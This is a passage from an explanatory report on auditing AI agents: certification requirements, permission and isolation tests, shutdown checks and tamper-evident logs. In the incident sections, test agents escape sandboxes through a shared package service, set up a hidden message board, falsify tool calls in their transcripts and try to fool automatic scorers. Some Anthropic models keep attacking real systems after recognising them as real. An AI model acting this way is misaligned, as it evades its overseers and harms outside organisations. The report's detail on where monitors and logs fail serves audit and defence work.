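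The approval rule has a different gap, because an agent that needs €9,800 of equipment could place two orders of €4,900 without needing approval for either. Koch warns that an agent's steps can each look harmless but together produce an unacceptable result, and suggests evaluating whether a control takes earlier actions into account. A script could add up each vendor's orders over a week. But two orders in a week may be ordinary, so a person has to choose the period and review what the script flags.

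Fairness is the only requirement with a low rating, because "fair and contestable" is too open-ended for a fixed check before each action. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. A machine could enforce and verify a simpler rule, such as a cap of 40 per cent of orders per supplier, but a ranking that always put small suppliers last could still comply. Koch warns more generally against narrowing a broad requirement into "a misleading heuristic".

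The ratings are one researcher's judgements about an invented case. Koch describes the criteria as heuristic and leaves testing them on real agents to future work, so nobody knows how often two people using the rubric would give the same rating.

### AIUC-1 and its 49 requirements

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to audit against the standard, an independent auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical tests that include thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC also issues the certificates and insures agents.

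Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to check which agent it covers. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows. Software can compare the version numbers of the certified agent and the one on sale, but a person has to judge whether the two are close enough.

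Aguardic, a company that sells software for meeting the standard, sorted the requirements in March. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) counts 49 active requirements after a merger earlier in the year. It puts 23 in a group that software can enforce and 26 in a group that needs human work. Its lists of requirement numbers give this breakdown:

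| Domain | Examples of what it covers | Total | Software can enforce | Needs human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | Data policies, leaks of personal data | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B. Security | Adversarial inputs, access rights | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| C. Safety | Harmful and out-of-scope outputs | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| D. Reliability | Invented facts, unsafe tool calls | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E. Accountability | Failure plans, supplier checks, logging | 15 | 3 | 12 |
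| F. Society | Cyber attacks, catastrophic misuse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | | 49 | 23 | 26 |

The count of 26 is right once four entries are removed from the printed human list. Two of them, E007 and E014, don't appear among the 49 requirements in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, an outside listing of the January 2026 version. The other two cover documents that a firm must collect from its model provider for the two requirements in domain F, and Aguardic has already counted those requirements as enforceable.

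This confirms the total only for the January version, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 changed 26 requirements (unrelated to Aguardic's 26). The source is weak, but if the figure is even roughly right, a sorted list of controls can go out of date within months.

Aguardic's product page, *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code*, also makes a broader claim, describing all 49 requirements as 64 rules that run automatically. But a table on the same page lists 17 representative requirements and marks 13 as covered, one as partly covered and three as not covered. A buyer who read only the description could easily believe that the software replaces the 26 pieces of human work.

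#### What evidence the standard expects

AIUC-1 sorts its evidence into four categories:

- technical implementation, such as configurations, code and logs
- legal policies, such as terms of service
- operational practices, such as review notes and process documents
- third-party evaluations, meaning reports by outside assessors

Aguardic says that most of the evidence for its 23 enforceable requirements is technical. That may be true, but some of the 23 also need documents that one person has to write and another has to read.

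Requirement C007, for instance, is to flag high-risk outputs for human review. Software can do the flagging, so Aguardic lists C007 as enforceable. But *Flag high risk outputs*, from myctrl.tools' online copy of the standard, puts the criteria for "high risk" under operational practices and calls for a document that defines them. A script can confirm that the document exists and that the alerts fire. An auditor has to read the criteria and find out whether anyone acts on the alerts.

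The acceptable use policy, E010, is similar. myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* lists first a legal document that states what users may not do, and its second item of evidence concerns software that detects violations. A script can count detected violations, but a person has to judge whether the policy prohibits the right things.

A script can't always check evidence, even when the evidence is purely technical. *Prevent PII leakage*, from myctrl.tools, covers control A006 on leaks of personal data. It lists a screenshot of the code that filters names, email addresses and similar identifiers as typical evidence. Someone has to look at the screenshot, and it doesn't show that the agent ran that code in a given month, such as March. Aguardic suggests exporting the active rules together with their history. This is better because a script can check the export for gaps, but the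 firm under audit still runs the software that produces it.

Logging, E015, has the same weakness. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* gives a screenshot of logging code or configuration as typical evidence. That is close to State A in Zhao's case, where the auditor had settings but no record of what the agent did. An auditor can get better evidence by running a script over the log itself. HITRUST lists fields the script could look for in each entry, including the exact input and output, the time, the user account and the model version. If the log has those fields and the auditor can compare it with a second writer's record, most of E015 belongs in the automated group, where Aguardic put it.

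#### Enforced by machine, verified by people

The harmful-output filter, C003, is the clearest example of why Aguardic's groups can't serve as an audit plan. Aguardic counts a control as enforceable when software can apply rules and produce evidence without a person stepping in each time. A filter fits that definition because it can check every reply in a fraction of a second.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 replies in a month to a filter, which blocks 120 and lets 9,880 through. A script can confirm that the filter ran 10,000 times, but it can't count the harmful replies among the 9,880, because the filter classed them all as safe. So the auditor has a person read 300 of them, chosen at random, and three turn out to be harmful. That suggests about 99 harmful replies got through, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 290.

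If all 120 blocked replies were harmful, the filter caught a little over half of the harmful replies. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the missed replies could do. That rate might be tolerable for rude remarks from a shopping assistant, but not for wrong doses from a medical one. A second reader might also disagree about the three.

Even stronger proof that the filter ran wouldn't establish safety. Koch makes this point by citing research on Proof-of-Guardrail, a method for proving that a safety check ran. HITRUST also has assessors examine the policies and procedures behind an output filter, so C003 is a mixed check. D001, which covers invented facts, is mixed too. Aguardic itself says that detecting invented facts relies almost entirely on semantic evaluation, a judgement about meaning, because they look plausible.

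Filters that look for a fixed pattern are easier to verify. C006 covers security vulnerabilities in outputs, and its evidence in myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities* includes blocking unsafe web addresses and checking structured outputs against a safe format. A script can send a known unsafe address through the filter and check whether it is blocked. A person still has to identify the kinds of attack that no existing pattern covers.

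#### Run by people, verified by machine

Aguardic puts user access rights (B007) and the security of the environment the model runs in into its human group because, it says, these requirements belong to a firm's existing security practices. But a script can read from the configuration who has an account, even though people usually decide who gets one.

The auditor might use a script to compare the list of accounts for the agent's control panel with the personnel department's list of current staff. If 12 accounts have administrator rights and two belong to people who left in May, the script will find those two violations. It can also check that everyone uses a second login factor. The auditor should ask managers whether the other ten people need administrator rights, and ask staff whether they share passwords, since the account list doesn't show when several people use one account.

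Aguardic's sorting is inconsistent here. Its enforceable group includes A006, on personal data, and the evidence for A006 includes a screenshot of the access configuration or a list of user roles. Nearly the same check for the agent as a whole is in the other group.

Scripts can largely check at least two more requirements in the human group. In LatticeFlow's wording, E009 requires systems that "continuously monitor and audit third-party access", and a script can check whether such monitoring ran and what it recorded. E011 requires a record of where the firm processes data. Cloud settings usually show each server's region, so a script can compare them with that record, although a supplier's subcontractors may not appear there.

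The six requirements for outside testing are in the human group for a different reason: the firm has to hire a tester. Much of the testing is automated, as with AIUC's thousands of prompts, and a script can check that the tests ran on the current version of the agent. But people have to judge whether the tester was independent and whether the prompts resembled real attacks.

Aguardic sorted other requirements correctly, including C001, the risk taxonomy. myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy* calls for categories with severity levels and examples that suit the firm's industry and its use of the agent. A script can confirm that each category has a severity level, but noticing a missing category takes someone who knows the business. A missing category would also affect the automated checks, because C005 and C008 require the firm to block or monitor the risks in its taxonomy. Software that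 checks only those risks can report complete coverage even if the taxonomy is incomplete.

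## Checking permissions, isolation and shutdown

An auditor usually does best to start with the technical controls, because scripts can run most of the checks and the results show her what to focus on when she talks to staff. She first confirms that the agent in use is the one the firm documented, and compares its permissions with its task. She then tests whether it can reach systems that should be off limits, and whether everything it started stops when someone shuts it down. Any of these checks can pass even when it rests on a wrong assumption, as happened in two sets of incidents that came to light in July 2026.

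### Matching the agent to its documentation

An agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same. A firm might rewrite the instructions, or change the email tool to accept a list of recipients instead of one. Test results and approvals for the old version may then no longer apply, so Zhao wants run records to identify the versions of the tools and controls as well as the model.

If the auditor checks only the configuration file, she may miss a process that started before the last change and still runs under the old settings. She also has to find out what each version number covers. The document agent's log lists version 2.4.1, but the firm could change the email tool or the approval policy without changing that number. A hash of each file would reveal the change. When a supplier hosts the model, the firm often sees only a name, so the auditor has to ask whether the supplier ever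 changes the model behind it.

A nightly comparison can also miss gradual change. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from other safety-critical industries to analyse how a generic AI company controls its internal coding agents. They worked from public material, including AI companies' safety frameworks. These describe how companies enforce rules on access, permitted commands and sandboxing (running an agent in a restricted environment), but not who writes the rules. Reviewers look at each change separately, and the public material mentions nobody who reviews the combined effect of the changes. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people, so an auditor with inside access should ask whether they do.

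Suppose a firm approves an agent in January to contact three outside domains. Engineers add one domain at a time, each with an approved request, and by December there are 20. A nightly script that compares the deployed list with the latest approved one passes every time because the two always match. A second script could compare December's list with January's and report all 17 additions together. A person would then have to decide whether the firm would have approved them as a group.

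### Comparing permissions with the task

A script can easily list an agent's permissions, but deciding which ones the task needs is much harder. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic methods do this, using 1,187 agent configurations collected from six sources. Each method had to flag the permissions that the agent's stated task or role didn't require.

They scored the methods with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision P, the share of flags that are right, with recall R, the share of excess permissions that the method finds:

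F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The trivial method, flagging every permission, finds all the excess ones (a recall of 1) and scored 0.601. Five simple rules based on security guidance, used together, scored 0.654 with a recall of 0.910. These figures imply a precision of about 43 per cent for flagging everything and 51 per cent for the combined rules. For every 100 excess permissions, flagging everything would also raise about 133 false alarms, while the combined rules would raise about 87 and miss nine excess permissions.

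The overall score hides large differences between sources, which Zhao reproduced in a separate rerun:

| Source | What counted as excess | Flag everything | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents | What two language models both judged excess | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n, templates for automated workflows | What two language models both judged excess | 0.154 | 0.411 |
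| MCP, servers that offer tools to agents | What two language models both judged excess | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent, a test set of attacks on agents | The attackers' tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | Tools the agent didn't use in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Invented configurations | Permissions the researchers had added | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All | | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two sources, the combined rule did slightly worse than flagging everything. Its best result, on InjecAgent, is the least informative because every list from that source puts the user's tool first and the attackers' tools after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any tool names, finds all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms. A vendor could honestly report such a score, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about her own agents.

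A language model did somewhat better than the rules, scoring 0.695 against 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. But its scores ranged from 0.362 to 0.744 on the three sources that other language models had labelled. Zhao and colleagues regard CrewAI and n8n as the best evidence about the methods. However, the labelling models agreed least on those two sources, and no person has yet checked a sample of the labels.

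None of these methods can settle whether an agent has only the permissions it needs. They can give an auditor a list to work through, and so can a simpler script that lists the permissions an agent had but didn't use. That script can flag permissions the agent needs, because one that went unused in March may be essential for an annual task in December. It can also miss permissions that are too broad. The document agent uses its email permission all the time, but it can write to anyone when it only needs to write to one lawyer.

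For each doubtful permission, the auditor can ask the task's owner why the agent needs it. If the answer is vague, the firm can remove the permission from a test copy of the agent and see whether the copy still does its job.

### Testing isolation from the inside

A firm that says its agent has no internet access can usually show a setting that blocks outgoing connections. The setting may be real and still not apply to the machine the agent runs on, or another service may offer a way round it. So the auditor should read the settings and then test them from where the agent sits:

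1. Start the test in the same environment as the agent, with the same credentials.
2. Try to contact an outside server that the auditor controls, and look for the attempt in that server's own log.
3. Try a permitted connection too, since a broken test program would also report that nothing got out.
4. List every internal service the agent may use, and find out what each one can reach on the agent's behalf.
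5. If the firm says that separate runs can't communicate, check whether one run can see anything that another has left behind.

A script can do the first three steps in seconds, but the fourth starts with a person who knows the network, because the auditor can't test a route she hasn't been told about.

The tester doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, because checking whether something has crossed a boundary can be easier than doing the agent's task. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, compares this to a network rule, which can block internet access without predicting the agent's plans. Lu proposes an independent verifier that tests whether restrictions work in practice, keeps its criteria and records where the agents can't change them, and repeats the test whenever the relevant configuration changes.

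A pass still covers only the conditions that the verifier checked. If ten escape attempts fail, the auditor can report that those ten routes were closed on that day, but an agent that works on a problem for hours may find another route.

### Confirming that everything has stopped

An agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped, because it may have started a program that runs by itself, passed work to another agent or scheduled a job for the next morning. Lu therefore wants a verifier to look for anything that could continue or restart after a shutdown. An auditor could turn this into four checks.

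| What may outlast the agent | How to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it started | List the running processes on every machine it could use | A machine that isn't on the auditor's list |
| Delegated and scheduled work | Search job queues, schedules and the task lists of other agents | Work that it handed over through a channel nobody records |
| Access | Try its credentials after the shutdown | Other accounts that it created or took over |
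| Saved instructions and changed settings | Compare shared storage and settings with their state before the run | Instructions that another agent has already acted on |

Trying the credentials is better than reading a status page, because an authorization server may list a grant as revoked while a credential it issued earlier keeps working until it expires. With the one-hour credential, the agent's programs could keep access for up to an hour.

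The order of the steps also matters. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Staff have to disable that program before they stop the agent, so they need a record of what each agent has started. In an emergency, they should stop the agent first and verify afterwards. Shutting down an agent cannot recall an email or undo a change to another company's system. Lu describes a design but reports no trial of it, so it is unclear how complete such records would be in practice.

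People also have to know who may give the order. In the public frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with the power to widen an agent's deployment, but none with the power to narrow it or to pause the agent. An auditor can ask three engineers separately whom they would call at night, and compare the answers.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers by having them look for data hidden in an invented network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in six test runs broke into the real systems of three organisations, and that the earliest incidents date from April. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment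 it was using.

Nobody had tested the assumption that the environment was offline. The models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get out, so one connection attempt from inside would have shown that the prompt and the test plan were both wrong. An auditor who only compared the two would have found that they agreed. Anthropic lists validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

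The records were good enough to reconstruct what happened, but only once someone reviewed them. On 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The transcripts showed that in four runs, a model had taken credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

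The affected organisations probably would not have raised the alarm, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The six runs also don't measure how often the isolation failed, because they include only runs in which a model got into somebody's system, and not those in which the connection was open but the model never used it.

Anthropic infers from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked that they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. That description fits much of what happened, but the evidence is mixed. In all four runs against the first company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on, whereas the model in the third incident stopped when it recognised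 this. Anthropic also thinks a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet, but nobody has tested this.

Transcripts can't show what caused the misunderstanding between the two companies. An investigator has to ask both of them who was supposed to close the connection and who was supposed to check. Irregular is carrying out its own investigation, and Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

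### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in separate containers with no direct connection to the internet. However, they could install software through a shared internal package service that could contact the outside world. The design relied on the false assumptions that agents without a direct connection had no connection at all and that agents in separate containers couldn't communicate.

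A simple isolation test would have missed this, because a direct connection from the container would have failed as intended. Even a careful test of the package service might have missed the route out, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. But if an auditor had asked who shared the service and what it could reach, the auditor would have seen that the isolation depended on one piece of software having no serious flaws.

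OpenAI also had earlier evidence against both assumptions.

| Date | What the records showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages through the package service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation; on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
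| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed, then signs that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and began fixing the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents started a new message board and began to reach the internet | OpenAI found out only after a further alert, on 19 July |

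The monitoring worked on 27 June and again on 5 July. After the first alert, a person decided that the evaluation could continue, and comparing settings can't check a decision like that. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

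The restart on 7 July also relied on the assumption that the fixes had closed the way out. Within two days, agents had found another way out. A new isolation test might not have revealed that route, but checking whether one run could still leave something for another to read might well have exposed the new message board.

#### What the records established

At first, neither company could have identified the attacker from its own records. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and the name of OpenAI's package server appeared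 in its investigation. Each company had unknowingly kept a second record of the intrusion that the other could check against its own.

The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

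METR tested how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out this limitation, OpenAI searched for any use of the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first batch.

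#### What the investigators had to infer or ask

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. It checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. It never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In these calls, the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. All of them were small, obvious trials, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it published its own. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI which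 logs it meant.

The agents' motive is also an inference. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat on their tests by finding the solutions. METR, which read the agents' written reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the choice of control, because blocking access to the answers wouldn't stop an agent from trying to fool the scorer.

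METR had AI agents read most of the transcripts because many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that they misled it. CatchBench gives another reason for caution about relying on AI agents. When language models had to identify the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs, the best of the original 11 was right 45 per cent of the time, and two newer models were right between 45 and 50 per cent of the time.

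The investigators had to rely on people to answer other questions. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how staff had assembled the data. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts, but they had to accept its statement that it had not.

#### Whether the shutdown was complete

The response to the incident is a good test of Lu's advice about shutdown. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the evaluations, disabled 311 stores the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff had reported every workload using that family of research models as shut down. They later found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Finding it required a search for whatever was still running, because a list of the workloads staff had stopped could not have revealed it.

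On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the package service by using material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials would not have removed that material, so an auditor has to search shared storage as well as test whether old credentials still work.

OpenAI now plans automated probes that repeatedly test whether its controls work, and a tool that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The published evidence that the shutdown was eventually complete therefore comes from OpenAI. The company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

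## Checking logs and receipts

METR's investigators had to accept OpenAI's statement that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. With the right records, an auditor can rely less on such statements by using cryptography to check that nobody has changed a log since a certain time. This check doesn't establish that the log included everything the agent did. Zhao notes that firms often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. A buyer can easily take that to mean the logs are complete.

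### How a log is sealed

Suppose a firm's agent pays supplier invoices through a bank. The agent's harness logs three payments: €400 to Alder, €250 to Birch and €900 to Cedar. Anyone who can edit the log could later change €250 to €25.

A hash chain makes that edit detectable. Like the attachment hashes in the email case, each hash is a fingerprint of a text, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. Each entry in the chain stores the hash of the entry before it:

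- the Birch entry contains H(Alder entry)
- the Cedar entry contains H(Birch entry)

If someone edits the Birch payment, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the Cedar entry. A script finds the mismatch by recomputing every hash in order.

The chain can't expose a change to the last entry because nothing follows it. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner edited an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten different positions, and the chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry. Someone who controls the whole log can also change the Birch payment and recompute every later hash, which leaves a chain as consistent as the original.

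The harness signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly these entries. An outsider who alters the log can't produce a new valid signature, but the harness can, and so can an administrator with access to the private key. The auditor therefore has to find out who can use it. She should also get the public key from somewhere other than the log's folder, since a forger could replace both.

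An outside party must keep a copy of the log's latest hash, called a checkpoint, so that the audited party can't rewrite the log without being detected. Suppose the firm sends a checkpoint to a customer at noon. The customer learns nothing about the payments from it, but if the firm later rewrites the morning's entries, the hash of the new version won't match the customer's copy.

A checkpoint can also expose a fork, in which a firm shows one version of its log to a customer and another to a regulator. Each version has its own valid chain. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking the chain alone exposed none of ten forks, while comparison with an outside commitment exposed all ten.

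Most systems send a checkpoint for a batch of entries. They hash the entries, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. To confirm that one payment belongs to a batch of 100, an auditor needs only that entry and about seven other hashes, so she doesn't have to see the other 99 payments. Bindschaedler and colleagues then link each batch to the one before it:

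Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, ‖ denotes concatenation, and Rₜ is the checkpoint sent to the outside party. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next checkpoint will no longer match the value recomputed from the remaining batches.

Entries written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. If an agent produces one event per second and there is a checkpoint every 100 events, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries. The intruder can also put anything in later entries.

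Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, adds that a checkpoint gives only the latest time a record could have been made, not the time of the event. If two agents submit records at the same time, the outside party may receive them in a different order from the actions. A compromised logging program could also replace a real message with a harmless one before anything is hashed, and the checkpoint would then protect the substitute.

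A receipt covers one action and has its own signature, so an auditor can check it without the rest of the log. Its value as evidence depends mainly on who signed it.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody changed an earlier entry without also rewriting the later ones | A changed last entry; a complete rewrite |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed these exact entries | Who used the key; whether the entries are true |
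| Outside checkpoint | The entries existed in this form by a certain time | Whether they were true then; anything written since |
| Receipt | A particular signer vouched for one action | Whether the signer was honest; actions without receipts |

### Why a perfectly signed log can omit a payment

Suppose the agent made a fourth payment that morning, between the Birch and Cedar payments, sending €700 to an account that doesn't belong to any supplier. The harness never logged it. The Cedar entry still contains the correct hash of the Birch entry, the signature is valid, and the log matches the customer's noon checkpoint. If the harness numbers its entries, they still run from 1 to 3 without a gap. The checks all pass because they cover only the three logged entries, which nobody has changed.

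Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, or "worlds". In the first, the agent made three payments, all of which followed the policy. In the second, it also made the €700 payment, which broke the policy. The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that is never wrong can therefore only return "undecidable". This is Lemma 1, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

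Corollary 1 applies the lemma to any independent records the auditor has. If a forbidden action could always have taken place without changing any of them, she can never support the claim that every action complied. By Corollary 3, sealing the log doesn't help. A payment omitted from the log changes neither the signed entries nor an outside party's checkpoint of them, so both still verify.

The bank's own statement helps because the €700 would appear on it. But the corollaries give only necessary conditions. As with the mail gateway, the auditor also has to know that no payment could take another route and that the people who run the agent can't edit the record. If the agent also had a company card, a card payment could be missing from both the bank statement and the log, and the two would still match.

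A log sometimes contains a little evidence from outside the harness. If the bank numbers the firm's payments consecutively and the harness copies each number into the log, a jump from 2 to 4 shows that the record of payment 3 is missing. This check works because the bank assigns the numbers, and it fails if the harness changes them.

### What people and models notice in a harness's record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied how often real records are incomplete and whether a careful reader would notice, which Zhao's proof doesn't cover. They examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the harness itself wrote.

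A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found that no framework passed. No person rechecked this property, and the study left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

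Ordinary software can leave gaps too. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects them and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified program, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. Nearly all of these had been rejected, so few if any actions went unrecorded. But an auditor who wants to know what an agent *tried* to do also needs the rejected calls. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

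Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, each for at most seven minutes. They then gave the records to language models and asked what the agent had done, what fault it was fixing and whether anyone had altered the record. With the records, the models named the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with at most 17 per cent when they saw only the final code.

The models were much worse at noticing changes. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. The human readers were twenty volunteers. Three read each copy, and the table gives their majority view.

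| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations but wrongly flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude was the most useful reader overall but missed half of the alterations. It was also the model running the agents in these runs, which may have helped it. The researchers deliberately made the alterations hard to spot, so clumsier tampering would probably be easier to find.

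Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, which is close to guessing. It flagged all 14 invented paragraphs. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to label each passage they cited as either the agent's own words or something that corroborated them. The share they labeled as corroboration was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that a mechanical rule confirmed. An auditor who uses a model to read logs shouldn't let the same model judge how reliable those logs are.

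### Adding a second writer

A harness has to send requests to the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness, storing each request and reply, each program that started and each file that changed. Scripts then compared this outside record with the harness's own, without relying on a reader's judgment. The scripts found every missing reply and every invented paragraph in the 28 falsified aider runs.

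The strictest test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5 as the model. The researchers fixed all the matching rules before the first run, and the scripts saw one record at a time, as an auditor would. Of 66 altered copies, the comparison exposed 64:

- all 19 invented entries
- 16 of 17 rewritten entries
- 29 of 30 omissions

The check raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions found gaps in 15 of them, but these were real, left by tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The check missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last test output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the recorder had no copy of it.

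An auditor who tries this on a new system shouldn't expect such clean results at first. In an earlier test on 115 records, the scripts flagged 37 unaltered ones, even with the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, a final tool output that never goes back to the model. After the researchers extended the list, one false alarm remained. They could write the exceptions only because they understood each harness's record format.

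The researchers also gave a language model the matching rules and had it try to get 100 false log entries past them. The rules caught all 65 entries that contained new text. The other 35 repeated a sentence the agent had written, and all of them passed because the rule checked only whether the sentence occurred in the outside record. A stricter rule, which let each outside entry match only one log entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round once the researchers had fixed a flaw in it. It also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

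A harness could give false results to the model as well as to the log. In another test, a program changed failing test results to passing ones before either received them, so the stored model traffic was also false. But the recorder had also saved the exit codes, numbers that programs return when they end to show whether they succeeded, and these exposed all 11 false results. An auditor who can choose where to put a second writer should therefore put it as close as possible to the effect of the action, which for payments means at the bank.

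All of this assumes an honest operator, since the operator ran the recorder. For the 84 runs, the model's supplier had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the recorder's byte for byte. A firm can't edit its supplier's copies, so they are a useful check on the firm. But they aren't always available, and in later tests of two harnesses the supplier returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The tasks were also short and all run in one laboratory, so nobody knows how well the method works on an agent that runs for weeks.

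### Reconciling two records

The same comparison works for payments, emails or any other action that leaves a trace elsewhere. For the agent that pays invoices, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the period, the accounts and the types of action before reading either record. List the differences that are legitimate, such as bank fees that the agent never logs.
2. Get each record from the party that wrote it. The bank statement should come from the bank, and not as a file from the agent's team.
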